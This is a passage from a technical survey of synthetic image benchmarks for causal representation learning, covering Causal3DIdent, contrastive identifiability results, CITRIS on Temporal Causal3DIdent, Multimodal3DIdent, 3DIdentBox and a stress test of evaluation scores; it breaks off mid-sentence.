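| dragon | 0.35, 0.35, −0.35 | −sin p, −cos p | −(b + l)/2 |
| cow | 0.35, −0.35, −0.35 | sin p, cos p | −0.35 |
| armadillo | −0.35, 0.35, −0.35 | sin p, cos p | 0.7 |
| horse | −0.35, −0.35, 0.35 | −sin p, −cos p | −0.7 |
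| head | −0.35, −0.35, −0.35 | sin p, cos p | 0.35 |

Hares tend to blend into their surroundings, as Arctic hares do, and dragons tend to stand out. The z-position is centred on 0 for every class, so it does not depend on any other factor.

### Why alignment and high entropy isolate content

The theorem that von Kügelgen and colleagues wanted to test concerns an encoder f whose code lies in a unit cube with one dimension per content factor. The encoder minimises

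E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x))

where x and x̃ are a positive pair and H is differential entropy, a measure of how widely the codes spread. The theorem assumes that the renderer and its inverse are smooth and that the factors have a continuous density that is positive almost everywhere. Every style factor must also have some chance of changing within a pair, and its new value must be able to fall anywhere in some open range. An encoder that reaches the minimum then returns h(c), where c is the content and h is invertible.

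The proof first shows that the minimum of the objective is 0. The objective cannot be lower, because the squared distance is never negative and the entropy of a code in a unit cube is at most 0, a value only the uniform distribution reaches. Darmois's construction, which made age and height percentile independent in the earlier example, gives an encoder that reaches 0. It replaces the first content factor with its percentile, the second with its percentile among scenes that share the first, and so on. The resulting code is uniform over the cube and depends only on content, so both terms are 0. Every optimal encoder must therefore give the two images of a pair the same code and spread its codes uniformly over the cube.

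Suppose such an encoder still depended on a style factor. Because the encoder is smooth, its output would rise or fall with that factor throughout some region. Pairs in which the factor changes within that region occur with positive probability, and their two codes would differ. But the two codes must match at the optimum, so the code depends on content alone.

The proof must still show that the encoder does not map different content values to the same code. A smooth function that turns back on itself is flat at the turning point, so codes concentrate there. For example, if one content factor is uniform between −1 and 1 and the code u is its square, the density of u is 1/(2√u), which grows without limit near 0. An optimal h must produce a uniform code, so it cannot turn back on itself.

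This last step requires smoothness. The absolute value of the same factor also merges c with −c, but it is uniform between 0 and 1, so it reaches the minimum. The theorem excludes it only because it has a kink at 0. Networks of piecewise linear units, including the one used in these experiments, can produce such kinks, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also proved that if the encoder's architecture is invertible, so that it cannot lose information, aligning the content dimensions is enough without the entropy term. They proved the same guarantee for a generative model that matches the distribution of the pairs. The version with entropy is closest to common practice because InfoNCE with many negatives approximates the same objective. It aligns the codes of positive pairs and spreads codes out by pushing negatives apart.

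### Two ways to make a pair

With a renderer, an experimenter can choose which factors are content and which are style. A latent transformation gives the style factors new values, keeps the others fixed and uses the image that matches the resulting values. If only the three hues change, then class, positions and rotations are content by construction. A pixel augmentation edits the rendered image without specifying which factors change.

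Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared the two with the same encoder, a ResNet-18 with an extra fully connected layer and an eight-dimensional code, and reported averages over three random seeds. They trained it with InfoNCE and cosine similarity, as in SimCLR, on two edited versions of each image. The augmentations were SimCLR's crops, its colour distortion (random colour changes), and rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees, applied alone and together. A linear classifier then predicted the class from the code, and the kernel probe predicted everything else.

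The table gives class accuracy and R² for the pixel augmentations. Position and rotation are averages over three axes.

| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
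| small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| large crops + colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| small crops + colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| small crops + colour distortion + image rotation | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

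An encoder trained with colour distortion discards the background and spotlight hues almost completely and most of the object's hue, but keeps much of the object's position. An encoder trained with crops discards the object's position, because crops shift the object within the frame, but keeps the background hue almost perfectly.

When small crops are the only augmentation, the representation keeps only the background hue, and class accuracy is 0.14, which is chance for seven classes. A small crop may miss the object altogether, but nearly every crop includes some of the ground, so the ground's colour is the most dependable way to match two crops of one image. An encoder can do well enough on the training task by learning this colour and nothing about the object. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts. Colour distortion blocks this one because the two versions no longer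 share a background colour, and adding it to small crops raises class accuracy from 0.14 to 1.00. Experiments with SimCLR had already shown that the same two augmentations work far better together than apart on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In this run, with small crops alone, the kernel probe recovers the background hue from the eight-dimensional code with an R² of 1.00, but a linear probe reaches only 0.17. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the encoder had discarded nearly everything. The code probably follows a curved path over the sphere as the hue changes, since training pushes different images apart.

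### Their three conclusions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that image augmentations that leave particular factors unchanged are difficult to design. Rotating the image, for example, changes the object's position in the frame as well as its apparent rotation. The effects of combined augmentations are even harder to predict. Adding image rotation to small crops and colour distortion raised the background-hue score from 0.02 to 0.78. Their explanation is that cropping and rotation both encourage the encoder to keep background hue while colour distortion discourages it, so adding rotation can weaken the effect of colour distortion.

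"Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style" concludes that augmentations and latent transformations, which change the factors directly, generally affect groups of factors in similar ways. Changing the three hues directly gives an average object-position score of 0.59, against 0.61 for colour distortion, and both remove the background and spotlight hues. Changing positions directly leaves a background-hue score of 0.97, close to the 1.00 for crops. Object class is an exception. Every latent transformation preserves it perfectly (accuracy 1.00), but colour distortion (0.42) and large crops (0.28) mostly lose it.

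They attribute the difference partly to variation that pixel editing adds. Causal3DIdent represents each hue with one number, but colour distortion changes colours in about three independent ways and produces pictures that the renderer cannot make. The encoder can then learn to match features that correspond to none of the eleven factors. Augmentations also tend to change several factors together, which may violate the theorem's assumption that each style factor can vary freely.

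The paper's third conclusion is that augmentations which make class easy to read also vary all the other factors. It also describes class as the only content left when crops and colour distortion are combined, but the scores do not support this. Spotlight position is independent of class, so a code containing only class would score 0 on it, but the code trained with small crops and colour distortion scores 0.93. A crop can hide the object's position but keep the shading on its surface, which may be enough to locate the light.

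In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) describe augmentation more realistically, as changing every factor, some much more than others, instead of keeping content fixed and changing only style. They generalise the contrastive loss to these unequal changes and prove that it still recovers the factors. On photographs from CIFAR10 and ImageNet, the new loss recovered more of the information that ordinary training had collapsed, but a classifier trained on the resulting representation was less accurate. This suggests that some of what augmentation discards interferes with classification, as lighting and framing often do.

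Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the Causal3DIdent experiment with Barlow Twins, which uses no negatives. It makes each code dimension agree across the two views while decorrelating different dimensions, which spreads the code out in a weaker sense than maximising its entropy. An encoder that reaches the theorem's optimum also minimises the Barlow Twins objective, but the reverse need not hold. The results mostly matched those with InfoNCE, so the pattern does not depend on one loss. The researchers also found a similar trend, with some caveats, on MPI3D's real photographs of a robotic arm.

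### What class alone predicts

Dependence among the factors can raise scores here, as it did in the vector simulation, because a probe given only the class can still predict a cow's typical rotation. The paper does not report how much this contributes, but its table of class means is enough to calculate it.

Take one rotation angle. For a class centred on 0.35, truncation at 1 cuts off more of the upper tail than of the lower one, so the angle's actual mean is 0.26 and its variance is 0.172. For each angle, three classes lie on the positive side and four on the negative side. If all seven classes are equally common, the variance of their means is 0.26² × 48/49, or 0.067. A perfect probe that knew only the class would therefore score

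R² = 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.172) = 0.28

The same calculation for object hue uses all seven class means. The mean hue is 0.47 for armadillos, −0.47 for horses, 0.26 for heads and −0.26 for cows. It is 0 for the other three classes, because the hue of a hare or dragon follows surrounding hues that are positive as often as negative. The variance of these means is 0.083 and the total variance is 0.267, so predicting hue from class alone scores 0.083/0.267 = 0.31.

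Of the three position coordinates, class alone predicts only y, with an R² of about 0.46. The sine of the spotlight position p averages to zero, so class does not predict x, and z does not depend on any other factor. But cos p is never negative, so y is usually positive for cows, armadillos and heads and negative for hares, dragons and horses.

The first row below gives these baselines, and the other rows give the measured scores for latent transformations. "Positions" includes the spotlight's position, and the rotation column averages the three angles.

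| Factors changed within a pair | x | y | z | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *class alone, calculated* | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.28 |
| hues | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| positions | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| rotations | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| positions, hues and rotations | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

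When positions change within a pair, they are style, and the encoder should discard them. It does so almost exactly as the theorem requires. The x and z scores are 0.01, and the y score of 0.47 is close to the baseline of 0.46 because the probe predicts y from the class. When hues are style, the object hue score is also close to its baseline, at 0.30 against 0.31.

Rotation is content when only hues or only positions change, so the theorem implies that the code contains all of it. But the rotation scores in these two cases are 0.30 and 0.29, and class alone gives 0.28. The code therefore contains almost no information about rotation beyond what class provides, and it scores about the same as when rotation is style (0.28).

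Object hue gets intermediate scores of 0.46 when positions change and 0.41 when rotations change. In both cases the code also contains the background hue, which helps to predict the colour of hares and dragons. Class and background hue alone would give a score of about 0.35, so the encoder kept a little of the object's own hue, though far less than with large crops, where the score was 0.87.

The x and y scores of about 0.8 are also partly due to dependence between the factors. A probe given the exact class and spotlight position would score 0.55 on each. The increase from 0.55 to 0.81 accounts for a little over half of the remaining variance, so here the encoder did record object position itself, though imperfectly.

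In the bottom row, every factor except class is style, so an ideal code would match the baseline in every column. But the scores for x, z and spotlight position are between 0.14 and 0.20, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.11 or 0.12. The code has eight dimensions, more than seven classes need, so style may have filled the spare ones, as in the vector simulation. Spare dimensions are unlikely to explain the spotlight-position score of 0.93 with small crops and colour distortion, which is about six times the score in the bottom row.

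These baselines assume equally common classes and a perfect probe, and a different class balance would change them slightly. They also apply only when the class can be read from the code. With large crops, class accuracy was 0.28 and rotation scored 0.02, well below 0.28, because the code had also lost most of the class information.

### The z-position and the layer before the last

When hues change within a pair, all three coordinates of the object's position are content, and the theorem gives no reason to treat z differently from x and y. But z scores 0.15, against 0.81 for the other two, a loss that von Kügelgen and colleagues call inexplicable.

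They also probed the layer just before the code, which has 100 outputs. The score for z-position there is 0.88. The final code is computed from those 100 numbers alone, so the network extracted the z-position from the image and then dropped most of that information in the last step. The table compares the two layers.

| Factors changed within a pair | Layer | x | y | z | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
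| hues | code | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| hues | before the code | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| positions | code | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| positions | before the code | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| rotations | code | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| rotations | before the code | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The earlier layer keeps more information about every factor, including those that should have been discarded. When positions are style, z still scores 0.75 there. Rotation scores 0.58 when it is content and positions change, and 0.61 when it is the style being changed, so the training signal has hardly affected it at this layer. Most of the separation between content and style happens in the last step, the only place where the loss acts directly.

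People who use contrastive encoders usually discard the last layer, which is the one the theorem describes, and keep the layer before it. That earlier layer is more informative, but nobody has shown that it isolates content, and in these experiments it did not. Some information is missing from the earlier layer too. With small crops alone, it scores 0.00 on the object's hue, and its class accuracy is 0.20, only slightly above chance, so the network never extracted that information.

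The size of the code probably does not explain the loss of z. With hues as style, there are eight content factors, counting class, and an eight-dimensional code of fixed norm has only seven free directions. But one missing direction would not account for the loss of z and all three rotation angles, and the encoder trained with colour distortion scored 0.52 on z with the same eight dimensions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also found that their results were mostly insensitive to the number of dimensions.

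A better explanation may be that the entropy term in the theorem differs from its substitute in training. If a code ignored one content factor, its values would lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube. The entropy of such a code is minus infinity, so the theorem's objective would penalise the omission without limit. InfoNCE with a finite number of negatives penalises it only when the missing factor is needed to pick out the true partner. Suppose the code already separates the seven classes and divides spotlight position, x and y into ten steps each, which makes 7,000 combinations. If these were equally common, 1,000 random negatives would include on average about 0.14 images with the same combination as the starting image, so encoding z as well would rarely help to identify the partner. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments did not vary the number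 of negatives to test it.

The paper does not explain why the encoder captured x and y better than z. One reason may be that x and y are partly predictable from class and spotlight position, which the code already contains, whereas all the information about z has to be added.

Imperfect pairs might also contribute to the poor rotation scores. If Causal3DIdent's latent transformations relied on nearest-neighbour matching, as the 3DIdent pairs in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* did, content factors would differ slightly within pairs, and the loss would discourage the encoder from recording them precisely. But this would affect x and y as much as z.

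Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between their theory and experiments. The result holds for infinite data at the global optimum, while training uses finite data and non-convex optimization. The theorem also assumes continuous factors, but object class is discrete. Even so, the learned representations discarded style as predicted in most of the latent-transformation runs, once class is taken into account. They did not keep all of the content, however, and this part of the guarantee is harder to check on photographs.

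### From a block of factors to single ones

Even a perfect result on Causal3DIdent would recover content only as a block, within which x, y and z could be mixed in any invertible way. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) shows how to design augmentations that also separate the factors within the block. Unlike the earlier theory, it lets content fluctuate slightly between views around a stable average for each image, and it controls how much each factor fluctuates.

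Smith's example is a sprite whose horizontal and vertical positions are each jittered with normal noise. If the two noise variances are equal, the rotation problem returns, and the sum and difference of the positions fit the data as well as the positions do. Suppose instead that each image has a recorded strength s, and the variances are eˢ for horizontal position and e²ˢ for vertical position. At s = 0 the variances are equal and the rotation remains undetectable. At s = 1 they are 2.7 and 7.4, and the jitters in the sum and difference have a correlation of −0.46, which becomes +0.46 at s = −1. Only the original axes, up to order and scale, keep the two jitters uncorrelated at every strength.

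In the general model, the logarithm of each factor's variance is a linear function of the recorded strengths, and Smith calls a factor's slopes its variance fingerprint. If all fingerprints differ, the theorem guarantees recovery of every content factor up to order, scale and a shift. Factors with the same fingerprint remain mixed with one another but not with the rest. One recorded strength can distinguish many factors if their slopes differ, as the slopes 1 and 2 do in the example. The proof assumes that the fluctuations are normal and independent across factors, and that the renderer is smooth and never renders two different scenes as the same image.

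Smith modifies the contrastive loss so that each candidate image has its own average code and predicted variances, and adds terms that make the measured fluctuations match the predictions and remain uncorrelated. On synthetic data with a nonlinear mixing function, the method recovered the factors almost perfectly. On dSprites, it aligned code dimensions with factors better when the augmentations targeted known factors, even when the learner was not given the dimension that each augmentation belonged to. The experimenter still has to know the factors well enough to jitter them one by one. This is easy with sprites, which can be moved by shifting pixels, but shifting the pixels of a Causal3DIdent image would move the ground and shadows along with the object.

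## Versions with image sequences and with paired text

Smith's jitters separate single factors, but the experimenter must be able to change each factor by a controlled amount. Two extensions of Causal3DIdent give the learner other signals. One provides image sequences with a record of which factors an outside event disturbed, and the other provides captions that describe part of the scene.

### Temporal Causal3DIdent

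In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) turned Causal3DIdent into one long image sequence called Temporal Causal3DIdent. It has a version with only the teapot (150,000 images) and one with all seven shapes (250,000). The images are 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time.

Seven factors describe each scene: the object's position, rotation, hue and shape, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background hue. The object's position is one factor with three coordinates, and its rotation is one factor with two angles. Lippe and colleagues dropped the third angle because, when all three cover a full turn, different settings can produce the same orientation.

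Most continuous factors have a goal at each step, which depends on other factors. The factor moves halfway to the goal and picks up some normal noise:

next value = (current value + goal)/2 + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for positions and 0.15 for angles and hues. The goals for the horizontal and vertical positions are 1.5 sin α and 1.5 cos α, where α is one of the rotation angles. This angle follows the background hue, which drifts at random. The object therefore tends to stay near a circle of radius 1.5, and its place on the circle depends on α. The object's hue depends on its shape, much as in Causal3DIdent, and the shape has a 5% chance of being redrawn at random at each step.

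Interventions also interrupt these dynamics. At each step, each factor has an independent 10% chance of receiving a new value, drawn uniformly from its whole range. In about 48% of steps (0.9⁷), no factor receives a new value. The learner sees the images and seven yes-or-no labels showing which factors received new values, but not the values. A robot that logs its own actions would have a similar record.

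Time alone would not be enough to separate the factors. If two factors move with normal noise of equal variance, rotating them leaves the statistics of the sequence unchanged, as with the Gaussian pairs described earlier. Lippe and colleagues prove that the problem remains if interventions always affect both factors together or never affect either. They group the x, y and z coordinates for the same reason, since an intervention on position changes all three at once and the record of interventions can't be used to distinguish them.

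### How CITRIS uses the record

CITRIS, the method Lippe and colleagues propose, is a VAE with a 32-dimensional code. It learns to assign each code dimension to one of the seven factors or to a leftover block. A second network, the transition prior, predicts the next code from the current one. When it predicts the block for factor i, it uses only entry i of the intervention record.

If a dimension in the hue block also responds to position, it jumps when an intervention moves the object, even though no intervention on hue is recorded. With a prior standard deviation of 0.15, a jump of 1.5 is an error of ten standard deviations and raises the training penalty by 10²/2 = 50. A wider prior would reduce this penalty but predict every ordinary step less precisely. Keeping position out of the hue block avoids both problems.

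The theorem guarantees that each block captures the part of its factor that interventions affect. In one example, a ball sits in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box without changing its place within the box. Only the choice of box is identifiable as the intervened factor. In Temporal Causal3DIdent, an intervention replaces the whole factor, so the guarantee covers all of it. The theorem also requires that no entry in the record always determines another.

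CITRIS also has a small classifier trained to predict the intervention record from consecutive codes. Training pushes each block of the code to carry information about its own entry in the record but not about the others.

### A score for presence and absence

Von Kügelgen and colleagues measured whether content was present and style absent, but a code with one block per factor needs this check for every block. Lippe and colleagues do it with a matrix that has a row for each block and a column for each factor. For each row, they freeze the encoder and train a small neural network to predict all the factors from that block alone. Each cell holds the resulting R². (They also compute a version with Spearman's correlation.)

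This made-up example has two blocks:

| | Hue | Position |
|---|---|---|
| hue block | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| position block | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The "diag" score averages the cells where block and factor match, here 0.96. The "sep" score averages the highest other value in each row, here (0.02 + 0.60)/2 = 0.31. An ideal code scores 1 on diag and 0 on sep. In the example both factors are recovered, but changing the position block would also change the hue, which a probe on the whole code would not detect.

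The absence score works only if the factors are independent in the test images. In the training sequence, the object's position predicts much of its rotation, so even a block that encoded only position would predict α and appear to encode rotation too. Lippe and colleagues render 25,000 test images with independently drawn factors, fit the probes on 40% of them and score the probes on the rest. This removes the problem that made style scores hard to interpret in the two previous sections.

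They also change R² for the circular factors. The probe predicts a point on a circle, and 1 − cos(θ − θ̂) replaces the squared error, so predicting 359° for a true angle of 1° counts as a small error. If the angle is uniform, guessing gives an average error of 1, while a half-turn error gives 2. A probe that is off by a half-turn in 10% of images and exactly right in the rest therefore scores 0.8.

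### CITRIS and its baselines

Lippe and colleagues compared two versions of CITRIS with two baselines. SlowVAE, also used in the dSprites tests, assumes independent factors and ignores the intervention record. iVAE\* receives the same record as CITRIS, but its prior lets every code dimension respond to every entry. Neither baseline assigns dimensions to factors, so Lippe and colleagues matched each dimension to the factor it predicted best, which helps the baselines.

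CITRIS-VAE is the version described above. CITRIS-NF first trains an ordinary autoencoder to compress and rebuild the images, then freezes it. A normalizing flow, a network that is invertible by design, then rearranges the autoencoder's code into blocks.

The table also includes a recombination test, which swaps some blocks between the codes of two images and decodes the result. A supervised network then measures how far the factors in the new image are from the intended ones, with 0 being perfect and 1 being chance level.

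| Method | Teapot: diag | Teapot: sep | Teapot: recombination | Seven shapes: diag | Seven shapes: sep | Seven shapes: recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| iVAE\* | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| CITRIS-VAE | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| CITRIS-VAE, no classifier | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| CITRIS-NF | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

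CITRIS-NF nearly matches the ideal on both scores. Its recombination distance is also close to the measuring network's error on real images, which is 0.02 for the teapot and 0.05 for seven shapes.

Without the classifier, CITRIS-VAE scores about the same as iVAE\* on diag, somewhat better on sep and worse on recombination. Most of its lead on the teapot therefore comes from the classifier, which the theorem does not require. The theorem describes the best possible solution, and the classifier seems to help training reach it.

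The averages also hide factors that a model recovers poorly. With seven shapes, CITRIS-VAE has recombination distances of 0.54 and 0.71 for the two rotation angles, but at most 0.06 for each of the three hues. Lippe and colleagues trace this to blurry reconstructions. A teapot turned 180 degrees looks much the same in a blurred image, because the spout and handle change places. CITRIS-NF doesn't have to reconstruct the image while it separates the factors, and its distances for the two angles are 0.09 and 0.14.

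In another test, they trained the flow on five shapes and scored it on the other two, the cow and the head. Diag fell only from 0.98 to 0.94, but sep rose from 0.05 to 0.15. The frozen autoencoder had been trained on all seven shapes, so this shows that the separation carries over to shapes new to the flow, but not that the method can handle shapes new to the whole system.

Lippe and colleagues also fitted a causal graph to the CITRIS blocks to find which factors influence which. The graph matched the true one exactly for the teapot. With seven shapes, it had one false link, from shape to rotation.

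### Later tests on the sequences

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, used Temporal Causal3DIdent to test how many labelled images it takes to work out which part of a code describes which factor. They shuffled the blocks of a trained CITRIS-VAE encoder's code and tried to match them to the factors. With 10 labels, a neural network matched 37% of the factors wrongly, and with 100 it made no errors. Their method, a linear regression that favours using few blocks, got 3% wrong with 100 labels but took about a hundredth of the computing time.

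Predicting the factors' values was harder. With 10,000 labels, the neural network reached an R² of 0.65 on the matched factors for CITRIS-VAE and 0.74 for iVAE, and the linear method reached 0.44 and 0.48. Lippe and colleagues had ranked CITRIS-VAE above iVAE. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, though, because the probes differ and Fokkema and colleagues do not measure whether each block also encodes other factors.

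*Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses CITRIS-NF as a component, to separate the factors in images before fitting equations for how they change. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, however, CITRIS-VAE failed to recover the factors of a physical system, and also failed on synthetic data made to resemble it. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) builds a temporal version of Causal3DIdent from short sequences with 11 varying numbers. It scores the codes with a nonlinear probe and also plots them over time, since a code could match the factors in each frame and still follow their motion poorly.

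### Multimodal3DIdent

Many image collections have captions, but few have a record of interventions. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) studies what contrastive training recovers from an image and a text that describe the same scene. It extends the content-style theorem to pairs in which each half has its own renderer, private factors and encoder.

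The new step in the proof concerns the private factors. If the image's code depended on the background colour, which the text never mentions, the text's code could not change with that colour. The two codes would then sometimes differ, and the loss would not be at its minimum. The optimal codes therefore contain only the shared content, up to an invertible function.

To test this on images and text, Daunhawer and colleagues made *Multimodal3DIdent* (2023), with 125,000 image-caption pairs for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. A typical caption says that there is a green-yellow teapot at the middle right of the image. The factors fall into four groups:

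| Role | Factors |
|---|---|
| shared exactly (content) | shape (7 values), x-position (3), y-position (3) |
| shared in part (style) | object colour |
| image only | three rotation angles, spotlight position, spotlight hue, background hue |
| text only | choice of phrasing (5 sentence patterns) |

The image and caption only partly share the object's colour, because the image uses a continuous hue while the caption uses the nearest colour name from a randomly chosen palette of 10, 148 or 949 names. The same hue can therefore have different names in different captions, and each name covers a range of hues.

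Colour also depends on position. The hue range is split into thirds, one for each x-position, so an object on the left always has a hue in the lowest third. Within a third, the variance of the hue is a ninth of its total variance, so a probe given only the x-position would score an R² of 8/9, or 0.89, on hue. A high colour score on this dataset is therefore almost no evidence that the code contains colour. To deal with this, Daunhawer and colleagues also made a version in which all the factors are independent.

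### What the encoders kept

They trained a ResNet-18 on the images and a small convolutional network on the captions, using InfoNCE in both directions to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image. They repeated this for a range of code sizes. They scored continuous factors with the kernel probe and discrete factors by the accuracy of a small neural network classifier.

Both encoders captured shape and position well when the code had at least three or four dimensions. With more dimensions, they also captured the object's colour. In the version with independent factors, colour appeared only when the code had more than four dimensions, so in that version the encoders must have captured it using spare capacity. The image encoder mostly discarded rotation, spotlight position and background colour at every code size.

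The theorem assumes that the number of content factors is known. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate it by looking for the code size at which the validation loss stops improving much. This gave the right answer, five, in a simulation with plain vectors, but only a range of two to four on the image-caption pairs, where the true number is three.

The learned representation probably encodes colour because there are few distinct scenes. Shape and position have only 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 combinations, while each training batch has 256 pairs. On average, about four other captions in the batch therefore match an image's shape and position exactly, and colour helps to pick the right one. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes continuous content, for which exact matches never occur.

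Daunhawer and colleagues ran simulations that fit this account. They replaced the five content numbers with discrete ones and varied the number of classes each could take. The code picked up a lot of style when there were few classes and much less when there were many. If the five numbers are independent, three classes each give 243 combinations, so about 25 pairs in a batch of 6,144 have the same content as any given pair. With ten classes each, such matches almost disappear.

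The text encoder also kept some of the phrasing, which it should discard according to the theorem. The classifier identified the sentence pattern with 48% to 80% accuracy, where chance is 20%. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete. But in their simulations, discrete private factors were predicted only at chance level when the content was continuous, so discreteness cannot be the whole explanation. The five sentence patterns may simply leave slightly different codes that a flexible classifier can tell apart.

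Accuracy and R² are not on the same scale. An accuracy of 33% for x-position is chance level and means the code contains nothing about it, while an R² of 0.33 means the code contains something. Lippe and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probe's errors on shape with the errors from always guessing the most common shape. On that scale, the phrasing accuracies of 48% and 80% would become 0.35 and 0.75.

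Daunhawer and colleagues ran a stricter test on vectors to check whether a high style score means that the code contains style. Before generating the test data, they shuffled the content among the samples, which broke its link with style. When style depended on content but the factors within each group were independent, the style score was 0.87 in the ordinary test and 0.03 in the shuffled one, even though the encoders for the shuffled test trained for longer. Nearly all of the 0.87 therefore came from style being predictable from content. When the content factors depended on one another instead, the style score stayed at about 0.5 even after shuffling, so the code did contain style in that case.

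### 3DIdentBox

Daunhawer and colleagues also wanted a test with realistic images and only continuous factors. They used pairs of teapot images, with a metal teapot in one view and a rubber one in the other, so that the two views have different renderers. Bizeul and colleagues expanded this into the 3DIdentBox datasets, which sort nine factors into three groups: position, hues, and rotation (two angles of the object and one of the spotlight).

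In each dataset, one group of factors is content, another is style and the third is specific to a view, so there are six ways to assign the roles. *3DIdentBox_part1* (2023) has one dataset for each assignment, with no causal dependence between factors, and *3DIdentBox_part2* (2023) has the same six with causal dependence. A researcher can therefore check whether a method recovers content in general or only when the content is something easy to see, such as position.

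In the dependent half, one content factor influences another, one style factor influences another, and one content factor influences a style factor. The last link matters most for scoring, but it is weak. The style factor follows a normal distribution centred on the content factor, with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at −1 and 1. This noise is large relative to the range, so by a rough calculation the content factor predicts only about 9% of the style factor's variance, against 89% for colour in Multimodal3DIdent. A style score well above 0.09 would therefore suggest that style information has leaked into the representation.

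In the experiment by Daunhawer and colleagues, position was content and the three hues were style. The encoders recovered position once the code was large enough, and discarded the hues and the view-specific factors at every code size. When the researchers added causal dependence, some style became predictable, as expected. These results match the theorem more closely than the results with captions do.

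The continuous factors may not be the only reason. In the published datasets, a style factor's values in the two views follow the same wide normal distribution, so their correlation is only about 0.3 and the factor does little to help an encoder match the two views. A colour name in a caption gives much more information about the hue in the image. A test in which style is shared between views nearly as strongly as content would be harder, and more like the pairs people collect in practice.

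### What augmented single images cannot establish

When an encoder trained on augmented images loses a factor, the cause is hard to identify because nobody chose exactly what the augmentation changed. Temporal Causal3DIdent records every intervention. iVAE\* had the same record as CITRIS but mixed the spotlight's hue with other factors, so the failure came from the method rather than from missing information. The design can also test whether each factor has its own block, whereas the content-style theorem guarantees only one block for all the content together.

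The captions in Multimodal3DIdent never mention the background, so its hue cannot help match an image with its text, and the encoder mostly drops it. This removes the background-hue shortcut that von Kügelgen and colleagues found with small crops. The position test is easier than in Causal3DIdent, however, because a classifier chooses among three positions instead of predicting a coordinate.

Rendering both items in a pair from exact values also avoids the errors of nearest-neighbour matching. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) describes an experiment that obtained three views of each Causal3DIdent scene by searching for the closest stored image. Hues that should have been identical differed slightly between views, which the paper gives as a likely reason the encoders predicted some content, such as the object's hue, poorly.

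With captions, a learner can still recover the shared content only as a block, not as individual factors. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, prove that a learner can recover individual factors, both shared and private, without interventions if the causal links between factors are sparse enough. One of their conditions is that every kind of data has a counterpart with which it shares no factors, even indirectly through a third kind. Multimodal3DIdent has only images and captions, which share shape and position, so it cannot meet that condition. Testing the theorem in full would require a dataset with more kinds of data.

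## A stress test of the scores themselves

When a trained encoder scores badly, either the encoder or the score may be at fault. It is hard to tell which from the experiments on 3DIdent and its successors, because nobody knows in advance how good the encoder is. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by training no encoders. They drew the factors as random numbers, computed a code from them with a formula and scored the result, without rendering any images. Because they chose the formula, they knew whether the code separated the factors, mixed them or ignored them, so a wrong score could only come from the scoring method.

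They checked the scores because published work relies on them. They searched the main machine-learning conferences and journals from 2020 to 2025 for work on nonlinear ICA and on recovering causally related factors, and found 62 papers. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

### Constructed codes and four properties

Each test combines a way of sampling the factors with a way of building the code. The factors may be independent or correlated, or some may determine others. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the last case with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely.

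The codes range from a perfect one, which reorders and rescales the factors, to random noise unrelated to them. Others distort each factor separately, mix the factors linearly, leave some out, or use more dimensions than there are factors. Most tests use five factors and 1,000 samples, and average the results over five random seeds.

Joshi and colleagues ask four things of a score:

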